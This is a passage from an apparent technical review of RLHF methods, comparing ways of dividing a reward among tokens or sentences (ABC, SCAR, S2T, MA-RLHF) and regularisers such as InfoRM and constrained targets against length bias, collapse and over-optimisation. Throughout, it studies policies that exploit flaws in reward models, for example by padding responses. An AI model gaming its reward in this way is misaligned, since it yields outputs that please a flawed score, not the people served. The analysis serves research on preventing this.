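These experiments partly support Chen and colleagues, since a value model's task is harder when the only score comes thousands of tokens later. But changing how the algorithm used that score was enough to prevent the collapse.

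Dividing a biased reward among tokens leaves the bias in place if the token rewards still add up to the original total. If two paragraphs of filler raise a response's score by 0.6 points, they raise the sum of its token rewards by the same amount. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that dividing a reward can't correct a reward model's systematic errors.

Token rewards can also create a preference for length. In *Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025), almost every token earned a reward of zero or more, so adding tokens rarely lowered the total reward, and responses grew uncontrollably. Giving one score to the end token stopped the growth. Moving the sum of the token rewards to the end token wouldn't change the total, so the fix probably also depended on how the paper calculated that score.

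### Changing the granularity of the reward

In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained reward models at four levels of detail on the same preferences between whole responses, then used each in PPO. One level is the segment, a short phrase that begins wherever the language model's prediction of the next token becomes uncertain. In two further runs, they used a reward model at a different level from the one it was trained for.

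| Reward for a 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 policy | Length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Mean length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.9% | 1,473 |
| One score per response | 27.1% | 2,164 |
| Per sentence | 25.6% | 2,626 |
| Per segment | 31.1% | 2,257 |
| Per token | 27.8% | 1,940 |
| Segment model, averaged into one score | 27.2% | 2,079 |
| Whole-response model, applied to segments | 14.4% | 691 |

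Finer rewards don't reliably limit length. Responses grew longer at all four levels, most with a reward for each sentence. In the other two models that Yin and colleagues tested, segment rewards again produced longer responses than a single score, while token rewards shortened them in one model and lengthened them in the other.

The best-controlled comparison uses the segment reward model. Giving PPO a reward for each segment, instead of one average for the whole response, raised the win rate by almost four points, which is evidence that credit assignment affects quality. The control is imperfect because PPO adds up the segment rewards in the first case and uses their average in the second.

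Scoring segments with the whole-response reward model made the policy worse than it was before training and cut its responses to less than half their original length. The reward model had never learned to score unfinished text, a weakness Yuan and colleagues also found in value models.

Xu and colleagues compared document-level and paragraph-level rewards, using GRPO for both. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored each paragraph on how well it followed the outline, fitted the preceding text and addressed the question. On Qwen3-32B, training with paragraph-level rewards raised the overall score from 35.85 to 38.84 and outperformed document-level training on the same budget. Gemini also judged the results, but a Qwen evaluator ranked the methods in the same order.

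Their two methods also generate text differently, since document-level training compares eight complete documents, while paragraph-level training compares eight versions of a paragraph that follow the same text. To separate credit assignment from noise, Xu and colleagues added a control that samples paragraphs but uses the total reward, with larger groups to reduce the variance. It did worse than paragraph rewards, so they conclude that variance doesn't explain the whole gap. However, the control can't fully separate the two explanations, because larger groups only reduce noise and the rewards of earlier paragraphs add some.

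Gains are smaller when outputs are short. *Token-Level Credit Assignment Optimization for Generative Document Retrieval* (2026) trained models that write short document identifiers, keeping GRPO but replacing the single score per response with token-level rewards. The share of queries with the right document ranked first rose from 39.1% to 39.6% on one dataset and from 48.8% to 50.0% on another.

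### Which explanation fits each fault

Length bias arises in the reward model and its labels before policy training begins, so credit assignment can't cause it. Responses grow longer during policy training because of the reward and the update rule, and changing either one can stop the growth while each response keeps a single score. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, ordinary GRPO raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's average response length on a chat benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With a rescaled reward, responses averaged 1,178 tokens, and the benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8.

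The choice of reward model also affects response length. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), PPO responses approached the maximum length with a single reward model and with one method of combining four, while a more conservative method of combining them produced shorter responses. When Liu, Yin and colleagues changed only the loss, responses shrank instead of growing.

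Whether one score per response causes reward concentration depends on what the term means. If it means that the reward arrives at the last token, the single score causes it by definition, although giving every token an equal advantage spreads the training signal as evenly as possible. If it means that the score depends on a few tokens, the cause is the reward model. If it means that scores bunch together, the cause is the reward model and the policy's samples.

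Chen and colleagues' claim that a few influential patterns come to dominate training doesn't follow from their premises. If the reward model overrates a stock phrase, a single score spreads the undeserved credit over the whole response, whereas dividing the score precisely among its parts would assign that credit to the phrase itself. Yin and colleagues show examples in which a token-level reward model gave high rewards to only some of the letters in words such as "meditation" and "compassion". Their segment-level model rewarded whole phrases and gave consistently low rewards to repeated sentences.

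Reward-model collapse happens before policy training, so the way PPO or GRPO assigns credit can't cause it. Replacing the single score with segment scores wouldn't necessarily prevent it, because if the reward model is still trained only to rank responses by their total scores, Song and colleagues' argument applies to those totals.

A single score per response is most plausible as a contributor to training collapse. In long responses, it makes gradients noisier and values harder to predict, so training tolerates a poor value model or a high learning rate less well. But many runs with one score stay stable, and two token-level methods broke down at a high learning rate in Chen and colleagues' own tests, so a single score is neither sufficient nor necessary for collapse. NVIDIA's experience with larger reward models suggests that the reward model matters too.

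Nobody appears to have run the experiment that would settle how much the single score contributes to the instability. It would involve training the same policy on long texts many times, changing only the granularity of the reward, and counting how many runs collapse at each granularity.

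## Dividing the reward among sentences and tokens

Several methods leave the reward model unchanged and divide its score among the parts of a response. If the parts always add up to the original score and training does not discount later rewards, every complete response still earns the same total, so each policy's average reward and the best policy stay the same. Dividing the score can then change only how quickly and steadily training approaches that policy.

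### Shares from attention

When a reward model computes its score at the last token, its attention weights set how much it draws on each earlier token. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses these weights to divide the reward among the tokens. Its method, attention-based credit (ABC), averages the weights in the last layer and rescales them to sum to one over the response. A token with a weight of 0.1 in a response that scores 2 gets a reward of 0.2. This takes almost no extra computation, because the reward model calculates the weights anyway.

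Attention weights are never negative, so every token's reward has the same sign, even in a sentence that lowered the score. High attention also doesn't prove that a token mattered. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which ABC assigns much of the credit for a film review to its final full stop.

Chan and colleagues compared ABC with ordinary PPO and with a method that gives every token an equal share of the reward. When they trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, ABC reached ordinary PPO's highest average reward in fewer than half as many steps. In a dialogue experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, an automated judge preferred ABC's responses to ordinary PPO's 69% of the time.

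They also varied the length of the film reviews, from 20–30 tokens up to 140–160. Ordinary PPO became less stable as the reviews got longer, and it often reached a good policy and then lost it. The runs that didn't fail did about as well as those on shorter reviews. ABC and equal shares stayed stable at every length.

This is the clearest evidence that a single score at the end can contribute to training collapse. However, equal shares contain no information about which tokens mattered, so better credit assignment can't explain why training with them was stable. A likelier explanation is that every token gets some reward immediately, whereas with PPO's usual λ of 0.95, a score at the end barely affects early tokens. In the dialogue experiment, ABC also greatly reduced the value model's loss.

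The reviews in the test were short, and Chan and colleagues don't say how many runs failed. They also didn't search extensively for settings that would have kept ordinary PPO stable. Changing λ or pretraining the value model might also have helped, as it did in Yuan and colleagues' mathematics experiments.

### Shares from removing parts

SCAR (Shapley credit assignment rewards) measures how the score changes when parts of the response are missing. Suppose a reward model gives sentence A alone a score of 1, sentence B alone a score of 0, and both together a score of 3. Adding A first contributes 1, and adding it second contributes 3, so A's average contribution is 2. B's contributions are 0 and 2, so its average is 1. These averages are the Shapley values, and they add up to the full score of 3. Unlike attention weights, they can be negative.

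An exact calculation requires scoring every combination of parts, which means 1,024 scores for ten sentences and about a million for twenty. Cao and colleagues therefore group tokens into phrases or sentences and use an approximation that requires computation proportional to the square of the number of parts. They replace missing parts with blank spaces. This assumes that the reward model can score incomplete text sensibly, which Yin and colleagues' experiment with segments gives reason to doubt.

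*RED* (2024) also scores incomplete text, but only in reading order. Each token's reward is the change in the reward model's score when that token is added. These rewards add up to the final score minus the score of the prompt alone, so the best policy stays the same.

Cao and colleagues tested SCAR on three tasks, with five runs of each method. The table gives the average reward on test prompts.

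| | Ordinary PPO | Equal share for each token | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 16–24 tokens | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries, 53 tokens | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Dialogue, up to 256 tokens | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

Dividing the reward equally did worse than ordinary PPO on dialogue, although it had done better in Chan and colleagues' dialogue experiment, so spreading the reward doesn't reliably help. SCAR earned the highest reward on every task, but the rewards came from the same models used in training, so they can't show over-optimisation. Its lead was smaller with language-model judges, which preferred it to ordinary PPO in 61.2% of comparisons on summaries and 56.3% on dialogue responses.

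### Larger steps instead of smaller rewards

Chai, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *MA-RLHF*, leave the score at the end of the response but group consecutive tokens, usually a fixed number at a time, and treat each group as one action. The value model makes one prediction per group, all tokens in a group share an advantage, and PPO's limit on policy changes applies to the group's combined probability. The method is ordinary PPO if each group contains one token, and it treats the whole response as one action if there is only one group.

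Grouping brings early tokens closer to the reward. At the λ of 0.95 that Chai and colleagues used, the final score mostly affects the last 20 or so steps, which cover about 20 tokens in ordinary PPO and 100 when tokens are grouped in fives. ABC and MA-RLHF both reduce the number of steps between a token and its reward, ABC by making the reward finer and MA-RLHF by making the actions coarser.

On summaries, the new method reached the same reward as ordinary PPO 1.7 to 2 times as fast. On the dialogue dataset, it raised the final reward from 1.31 to 1.55 for a 2-billion-parameter policy and from 1.05 to 1.24 for a 7-billion-parameter one. People preferred its summaries in 74% of comparisons for the smaller policy and 69% for the larger one, but its dialogue responses in only 52% and 56%. Each test used 50 prompts, so the dialogue results are compatible with no difference.

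The best group size depended on the task and the measure. Groups of ten tokens gave the highest reward on dialogue, while treating the entire response as one action did so on summaries. GPT-4 judged groups of five best overall. Every group size tested gave higher reward than single tokens. These results are evidence against the idea that training needs finer-grained credit, at least for summaries averaging about 35 tokens.

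With grouping, the 7-billion-parameter run on summaries was still unstable at a KL coefficient of 0.05, and Chai and colleagues stabilised it by lowering the coefficient to 0.01. If they left ordinary PPO at 0.05, as their list of settings suggests, some of the grouped run's reward gain over PPO may come from the weaker KL penalty.

### One response through S2T-RLHF

Chen and colleagues argue that a sentence is a better unit than a token because people judge claims, instructions and tone, which mostly take whole sentences to express. Their method, sentence-to-token RLHF (S2T), first divides the reward among sentences and then adjusts each token's share within limits.

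Suppose a policy gives this answer to a question about a headache: "An adult can take one gram of paracetamol every six hours. Never exceed four grams daily. I hope you recover soon." The response has an advantage of 1. S2T processes it in four steps.

1. **Perturb each sentence.** S2T deletes one word, leaves the other sentences alone and scores the edited response. It makes up to three such edits per sentence. The example uses one.
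2. **Estimate its influence.** S2T also measures how far the deletion moves the sentence's embedding, the list of numbers that represents its meaning. A regression then produces an influence vector, which points in the direction in which changing the embedding would raise the score. With one deletion, the vector's length is roughly the change in score divided by the change in the embedding.
3. **Allocate shares.** A calculation based on Nash bargaining, a rule for dividing a joint gain, turns the influence vectors into shares.
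4. **Refine within limits.** A small neural network divides each sentence's share among its tokens, and S2T restricts how far any token's advantage can move from the response's advantage.

The third step gives each sentence i a positive coefficient βᵢ and a utility

uᵢ = the sum of (vᵢ · vⱼ)βⱼ over all sentences j,

where vᵢ is the influence vector. The solver looks for coefficients that make uᵢβᵢ = 1 for every sentence. Each sentence's share is its utility divided by the total. If the influence vectors are at right angles to one another, the solution is simple, because each utility equals the length of the sentence's vector.

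| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted word | "paracetamol" | "Never" | "soon" |
| Fall in score | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Change in embedding | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Influence | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Share of the reward | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Number of tokens | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Average token weight, relative to the whole response | 0.67 | 2 | 0.67 |

The first sentence has twice the share of the third but also twice as many tokens, so its tokens have the same average weight.

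Now suppose the network gives "Never" 40% of its sentence's share and the other five tokens 12% each. Their weights relative to the average are 4.8 and 1.44. S2T then sets each token's advantage to

A · [(1 − m) + m · clip(weight)],

where A is the response's advantage, m sets the strength of the adjustment and "clip" keeps the weight between two limits. Chen and colleagues' list of training settings gives neither m nor the limits. With m = 0.5 and limits of 0.5 and 2, "Never" gets an advantage of 1.5, the rest of its sentence gets 1.22 per token, and tokens in the other two sentences get 0.83 if the network divides those sentences equally. The average is 0.94, so clipping has slightly reduced the total credit.

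*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) uses a similar formula to divide several rewards at once. It starts with equal credit and increases m gradually during training.

### What the shares can miss

S2T can give a harmful sentence a large share of the reward. Suppose the second sentence had recommended forty grams a day, and deleting a word had raised the score by 0.9 instead of lowering it. The influence vector would point the other way but have the same length, so with vectors at right angles the sentence would still get half the reward. If the response had a positive advantage, training would reinforce its most dangerous sentence most strongly. If the advantage were negative, the large share would be appropriate.

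Negative shares don't always work better, though. Wu and colleagues divided the scores of reasoning steps among tokens and got better results when they ignored the sign of each token's influence.

When its language parser is available, S2T deletes only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. It therefore doesn't test numerals, even though Chen and colleagues name numerical values among the words that matter most.

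The network that refines the token shares has no labels to learn from. It trains with the policy on the same loss, which for each token is the advantage multiplied by −log π, where π is the token's probability. Taken literally, this loss doesn't direct the network towards important tokens, because in a response with a positive advantage, the network can lower the loss by moving weight to tokens to which the policy already gave a high probability.

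Chen and colleagues' theoretical argument for S2T also assumes separate, local rewards, but the method they used in training only reweights a single advantage for the whole response.

### Quality of the responses

Chen and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B with PPO on Anthropic's dialogue dataset, using a 2-billion-parameter reward model. They compared S2T with the alternatives using two judges, GPT-4o-mini and a 7-billion-parameter reward model from the same family as the one used in training.

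| S2T against | Wins and losses, GPT-4o-mini | Wins and losses, reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 53.0% and 36.5% | 51.1% and 39.5% |
| ABC | 51.5% and 38.0% | 48.7% and 43.8% |
| SCAR | 48.1% and 43.1% | 45.8% and 44.1% |

S2T clearly outperforms ordinary RLHF but only slightly outperforms SCAR. It also beat ordinary RLHF with two smaller policies, by 58.1% to 28.4% with Gemma-2-2B and by 56.8% to 29.8% with Qwen3-4B.

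S2T's results against the other methods carried over less well to new prompts. According to the reward-model judge, S2T beat ordinary RLHF on all four sets of safety-related prompts that the policies had not trained on. But it lost to ABC on two of the sets (46.9% to 48.9% and 42.4% to 46.4%) and to SCAR on a third set (44.4% to 49.6%).

Further experiments replaced one part of S2T at a time and compared each version with ordinary RLHF. Replacing the bargaining calculation with equal shares for every sentence lowered the win rate from 53.3% to 51.4%. Giving tokens equal shares within each sentence lowered it to 48.5%. With a simpler network for the token shares, the win rate was 52.9%. Most of the gain therefore doesn't depend on the elaborate parts of the method, and adjusting tokens within sentences matters more than the bargaining.

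Wu and colleagues also found a benefit from dividing credit within larger units. Adding scores for reasoning steps and dividing them among tokens raised accuracy by 5.8 percentage points over rewarding only the final answer, and the division among tokens accounted for 3.2 of those points. Their scores came from models trained to judge individual steps, so the result only indirectly supports dividing an RLHF score.

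### Stability in ordinary runs

Chen and colleagues measured stability over the first 1,000 steps and again over steps 5,000 to 6,000. They count lower values as more stable on all four measures.

| | Ordinary RLHF, early | S2T, early | Ordinary RLHF, late | S2T, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in PPO objective between steps | 0.0113 ± 0.0337 | 0.0010 ± 0.0130 | 0.0111 ± 0.0256 | 0.0072 ± 0.0136 |
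| KL divergence | 0.0041 ± 0.0025 | 0.0042 ± 0.0014 | 0.0052 ± 0.0014 | 0.0084 ± 0.0029 |
| Variance of reward scores | 0.11 ± 0.34 | 0.25 ± 0.37 | 0.24 ± 0.33 | 0.45 ± 0.42 |
| Variance of entropy | 3.12 ± 1.79 | 2.85 ± 1.75 | 2.95 ± 1.80 | 2.85 ± 1.91 |

The first row is the main evidence for S2T. The average change in the objective fell by a factor of 11 early in training, but only by about a third late in training. All four averages are smaller than their spreads.

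The size of those spreads makes it unclear what the row measures. Chen and colleagues describe it as the average absolute change, aggregated over three runs. Absolute changes can't be negative, and the standard deviation of three non-negative numbers can't exceed about 1.73 times their mean, but the early S2T spread is 13 times the mean. Either the spreads include variation between steps, or the averages include negative changes. If the averages include negative changes, an average near zero would show only that the objective had no overall trend, and the spread would be the better measure of fluctuation. The spread is also smaller for S2T, at 0.013 against 0.034 early and 0.014 against 0.026 late. S2T probably did make the objective steadier, but perhaps only by a factor of two or three.

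The other rows don't show a general gain in stability. Late in training, S2T's KL divergence was 60% higher than that of ordinary RLHF, and its reward variance was nearly twice as high. Neither is necessarily a fault, since S2T also reached a higher reward, which usually requires a policy to move further from the reference model. Entropy varied about as much with both methods. Ordinary RLHF didn't collapse in these runs, so the table compares only successful runs.

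### The runs that collapsed

The reward collapsed under both ABC and SCAR when Chen and colleagues raised the learning rate from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁵. It swung widely, fell below zero and stayed there for much of the run. The sustained fall matters more than the negative sign, because a reward model's zero point is a convention. ABC's KL divergence also began to spike after about 450 steps. S2T's reward stayed comparatively steady.

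ABC and SCAR both divide the reward more finely than ordinary RLHF. In a separate test of the first 500 steps at the same learning rate, ordinary RLHF and a version of S2T that divides the reward only among sentences usually stayed closest to the reference model. A version that only reweighted tokens drifted furthest. This is evidence against the idea that giving each response a single score is the main cause of instability, since ordinary RLHF should then have failed first. The results support Chen and colleagues' narrower claim that very fine credit can amplify errors in the reward model.

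Even that claim has little evidence behind it, because the collapse comes from one illustrative comparison and the methods' developers got different results. Chan and colleagues trained ABC at a learning rate of 1.41 × 10⁻⁵ and found that ordinary PPO, not ABC, failed on longer reviews. Cao and colleagues used the same rate for ABC and SCAR on film reviews and dialogue, with five runs of each, and reported no collapse.

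The experiments differ in the policy, the reward model, the KL coefficient and the batch size, any of which could change the highest safe learning rate. The implementations of SCAR may also differ, since Chen and colleagues describe it as a token-level method, while Cao and colleagues recommend sentences as the units for longer responses. Developers also tend to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. Nobody else appears to have tested S2T, and no study has compared all these methods over a range of learning rates with enough runs to estimate how often each one fails.

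### What the extra scoring costs

Chen and colleagues timed four methods on the same hardware.

| | Seconds per training step | Increase over ordinary RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 11.67 | – |
| ABC | 13.24 | 13.5% |
| S2T | 21.18 | 81.5% |
| SCAR | 26.98 | 131.2% |

Scoring the edited responses accounts for 8.8 of the 9.5 seconds that S2T adds, and this time would rise quickly for long texts. The three-sentence example needs up to nine extra scores, whereas a report of 150 sentences needs up to 450, and the reward model has to process the whole report for each one. The total amount of text it processes therefore grows with the square of the report's length.

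SCAR's computing time depends heavily on how finely it divides the reward. With a 1-billion-parameter policy, Cao and colleagues needed 48 GPU-hours for 1,000 steps when they divided the reward among tokens and 7 when they divided it among phrases, and the two versions reached similar rewards. In a comparison with one run per method, SCAR with phrases also reached a higher reward than ordinary PPO and ABC in the same computing time, while SCAR with tokens reached a lower one than ABC.

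Chen and colleagues compare quality after equal numbers of training steps, not equal training time. In the time S2T takes for 1,000 steps, ordinary RLHF could complete about 1,800. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, show that this choice can reverse the result. They tested a reward that scores each step of a solution by generating several continuations from it. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, this method beat ordinary GRPO when both had the same number of updates. But the continuations made up 91% of all generated tokens, and the method finished 14.3 percentage points behind GRPO at equal tokens and 7.8 points behind at equal training time. None of the four finer-grained rewards in the study beat GRPO at equal training time. S2T, ABC and SCAR don't generate continuations, so they need much less computation, but S2T has not yet been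 shown to beat ordinary RLHF at equal training time.

### A biased score stays biased

None of these methods can remove the reward model's bias from the total score, and S2T can also carry that bias into the shares it assigns. In the headache example, deleting "soon" lowered the score by 0.1. Even if the score fell only because the response was one word shorter, S2T would still give the closing sentence a sixth of the reward.

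More efficient training could even make the problem worse, because the policy may learn to exploit the reward model sooner. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They saw no more over-optimisation with ABC than with ordinary PPO, but did not study it fully.

The papers on ABC, SCAR and S2T also don't report how much each method lengthened its dialogue responses, so some of the wins could come from judges favouring longer answers.

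## Regularising the reward model and the policy

Chen and colleagues write that length bias, reward concentration and reward collapse "persist despite careful hyperparameter tuning and regularization", and infer that the cause is more fundamental than implementation. They cite four papers for the faults but none for the claim that they persist.

The four papers give the claim little support. MA-RLHF concerns slow learning from a score that arrives at the end of a response. The other three, all published in 2024, mainly study over-optimisation. Of these, only the paper on the InfoRM method compares response lengths. None of their main experiments measures reward concentration or checks whether different prompts get the same pattern of scores.

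Each of these three papers also presents a regulariser that reduced over-optimisation, even though the policy still learned from scores for whole responses. If regularisation can reduce a fault without changing the scoring, then finding that the fault persists under weaker regularisation is poor evidence that whole-response scoring causes it.

### A target for the reward

With an ordinary KL penalty, the developer sets a price on divergence from the reference model and lets training decide how high the reward goes. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, set the reward instead and let training find the closest policy to the reference model that achieves it. Their target is the "proxy point", the level of proxy reward beyond which the true reward falls. If Rᵢ is the policy's average on reward i and θᵢ is the target, their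 best method solves

minimise KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to Rᵢ = θᵢ for every i.

In practice, training maximises −KL(π ‖ π_ref) + Σ μᵢ(Rᵢ − θᵢ) and adjusts the weights μᵢ as it goes. Each weight μᵢ rises while its reward Rᵢ is below the target θᵢ and falls while Rᵢ is above θᵢ. The weight can become negative, in which case training pushes the reward back down.

With a single reward, the exact optimum has the same form as under a KL penalty, with μ in place of 1/β. In the earlier example of one short and one long response, a target of 0.65 gives μ = 2, which produces the same policy as β = 0.5. The constraint therefore sets β automatically but doesn't make better policies available. With several rewards, it also sets their relative weights.

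Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward measured word overlap between the generated line and the real one, and the other checked whether a classifier assigned both lines the same intent, such as asking a question. Neither reward came from a model of human preferences. To find the proxy points, the researchers trained policies on one reward at a time without a KL penalty and recorded where a separate evaluation score started to fall. They then fitted a surface to the results for both rewards, because the best target for one depended on the other.

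In five runs of 128,000 steps per method, the constrained policies scored higher in evaluation than ordinary PPO. The best constrained method also held up better when training lasted three times as long. Raising or lowering the targets by 10% gave worse results. A variant that maximised the rewards but capped them at the same targets did less well, which Moskovitz and colleagues attribute to unstable optimisation.

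The evaluation score averaged automatic measures that the researchers chose to detect over-optimisation, not to match human preferences. One measure, with a weight of one sixth, increases with output length. The experiment is good evidence that stopping at a target can prevent over-optimisation, but it can't show whether the method limits length bias.

The method also needs some access to the true reward to locate the targets, and its theoretical guarantee covers the average of the policies during training, not the final one. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* adapted it to a single learned reward model, using a stronger model as the true reward. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) aims to make the final policy converge, but its thresholds are minimum requirements for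 secondary objectives, so they don't stop the policy from over-optimising the main one.

### Preserving the language model inside the reward model

A reward model's new output layer usually starts with random values, and fitting it to preferences can distort the hidden states, the internal representations that the model learned from much more text. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, keep the old output layer alongside the new one and train both:

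loss = (1 − α) · preference loss + α · text loss.

The text loss is lower when the model would still be likely to write the chosen response. Yang and colleagues derive this loss from a contest between a reward model, which has to fit the comparisons, and an adversarial policy, which searches for responses that the reward model overrates. The derivation needs simplifying assumptions that the final method relaxes, so it motivates the method but doesn't prove that the method works. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) applies a similar argument to training the policy, where optimising against an adversarially chosen reward model leads to an ordinary supervised loss.

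The table gives the accuracy of reward models built on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench contain prompts and responses unlike the training data.

| Training comparisons | Method | Familiar data | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Ordinary | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 | Ensemble of three | 72.8% | 76.8% | 73.7% |
| 400,000 | Text loss | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
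| 40,000 | Ordinary | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 | Ensemble of three | 69.9% | 72.2% | 71.1% |
| 40,000 | Text loss | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

The text loss helped most on unfamiliar data and when comparisons were scarce. On both tests with unfamiliar data, a reward model trained with the text loss on a tenth of the comparisons outperformed the ordinary reward model trained on all of them.

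Yang and colleagues then trained proxy reward models on 20,000 comparisons labelled by a 7-billion-parameter model, which also served as the true reward. In PPO training with the ordinary reward model, the true reward began to fall early while the proxy reward kept rising. With the text loss, both rewards rose. In a best-of-n test with up to 405 responses per prompt, the true reward reached about 1.5 with a regularised 7-billion-parameter proxy and 0.5 with an ordinary one. The regularised proxies still did better when the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels.

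These experiments don't measure response length, and nothing in the text loss discourages a preference for longer responses. The printed formula may also need adjusting for long texts, because it uses the log-probability of the whole response and the loss therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. A 4,000-token report would count about 40 times as much as a 100-token answer.

### Squeezing out irrelevant information

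Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, force the reward model to summarise each response before scoring it. If X is the pair of responses, S the summaries and Y the human label, their objective is to maximise

I(S; Y) − c · I(X; S | Y).

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first term rewards summaries that predict the label, and the second, with weight c, penalises any other information they contain about the responses.

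Since neither term can be calculated directly, the reward model learns a noisy summary of each response, which worked best with 128 numbers. Training penalises the model whenever a number's distribution differs from a standard normal distribution. A number that has the standard normal distribution for every response adds no penalty and carries no information. Shifting a number's average from zero to m adds m²/2 to the penalty, so a feature has to improve the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty it adds.

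Miao and colleagues argue that the bottleneck removes length bias because people care about detail, not length itself. But the objective keeps whatever predicts the labels, whether or not people care about it. Length predicts the labels when people choose the longer response more often than not. It is also a single number, so it takes few bits to encode. A tight bottleneck could discard subtle features of the content first and leave the reward model more dependent on length.

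On about a dozen datasets, policies trained with InfoRM wrote much shorter responses than policies trained with an ordinary reward model. This is the only direct evidence about length in the three papers. But the comparison doesn't hold content fixed, and a regulariser that reduces over-optimisation in general might also shorten responses without removing the length bias. Scoring the same answers with and without padding would settle whether InfoRM removes it.

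The evidence on over-optimisation is stronger. The policy and proxy reward model each had 1.4 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter model served as the true reward. The true reward fell late in training under the ordinary reward model but kept rising under InfoRM. Adding a KL penalty helped the ordinary model up to a coefficient of 0.001, but larger coefficients lowered the final true reward. InfoRM did better than the ordinary model at every KL coefficient tested.

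Miao and colleagues also trained 7-billion-parameter policies on human preferences and had GPT-4 compare the results. Each cell gives InfoRM's wins and losses, and the rest were ties.

| InfoRM against | Helpfulness prompts | AlpacaFarm (unfamiliar prompts) | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 54.5% and 12.0% | 45.1% and 23.5% | 70.4% and 11.6% |
| The same, with a KL penalty | 49.0% and 19.5% | 38.5% and 26.3% | 68.6% and 9.8% |
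| Ensemble | 43.1% and 23.8% | 37.3% and 24.9% | 61.4% and 10.5% |
| Reward models with averaged weights | 41.1% and 25.5% | 30.3% and 29.2% | 63.1% and 18.3% |

InfoRM's responses were shorter than the ordinary reward model's, so a length bias in the judge is unlikely to explain InfoRM's wins over it. InfoRM's lead over averaged weights almost disappeared on the unfamiliar prompts, where better generalisation should have helped most.

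GPT-4 flagged responses as over-optimised if they were excessively cautious, ignored the request or repeated themselves. InfoRM's summaries of most of these responses lay far from its summaries of responses written before RLHF. In training with an ordinary reward model, a measure of this distance jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. A developer could use such a jump as a signal to stop training.

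*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, a follow-up by Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), penalises this distance during policy training. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a summary is from the supervised fine-tuned model's average, relative to the usual spread in each direction. If the summaries have 128 dimensions and follow a normal distribution, the squared distance averages 128 and exceeds about 168 for only 1% of responses. The share of responses beyond this threshold then serves as a measure of reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in the reward model. That share would be about 1% if training hadn't changed the policy.

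Miao and colleagues argue that this penalty restricts the policy less than a KL penalty does, since the policy can change its wording freely as long as the summary stays in the usual range. They report better results with the penalty than with InfoRM alone, and found the outliers with four language models on 15 datasets. They also object that correcting for length leaves the reward model's other false cues in place. But their own penalty does little to stop padding if the fine-tuned model already writes both concise and padded answers, because a padded answer then isn't an outlier.

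### Ensembles and shared mistakes

A developer can also train several reward models and combine their scores, commonly by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested this approach against the same kind of simulated true reward that Gao and colleagues used.

Suppose three reward models score a strange response 5, 1 and 0. The average is 2, but using the lowest score, 0, stops the policy from exploiting the one model that overrates the response. Now suppose they score a concise answer 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5, and a padded version of it 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1. The models disagree by the same small amount about both answers, so the padded one leads by 0.6 points whether we average the scores, take the lowest or penalise disagreement. Ensembles correct errors that differ between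 models, but reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share a length bias, which combining them would not remove.

Yang and colleagues found that ensembles, especially those using the lowest score, reduced over-optimisation but worked less well than their text loss. Miao and colleagues' ensemble of InfoRM models beat an ordinary ensemble by 48.7% to 15.6% on helpfulness prompts, so the ordinary ensemble had left errors that a better reward model could remove. In *Behavior-Supported Regularization*, only the more conservative rule for combining scores kept responses shorter, so the choice of rule can matter as much as the number of models.

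In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) survey reward models that judge reasoning. They conclude that many, especially those that output only a number, still have trouble generalising to new subjects, difficulty levels or formats.

### Why training needs a KL penalty

Regularising the reward model doesn't remove the need to regularise the policy. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that, without a KL penalty, the best policy always writes the top-scoring response. Any probability it puts on lower-scoring responses reduces its average reward. If one story scores 10 and a hundred others score 9.9, it writes the same story every time. This holds even if the reward is perfect and training explores every response, but it assumes that the policy can represent any distribution,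 that training reaches the optimum, and that there is a single best response. If several tie, the policy can divide its probability among them.

With the penalty, the training objective equals

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*),

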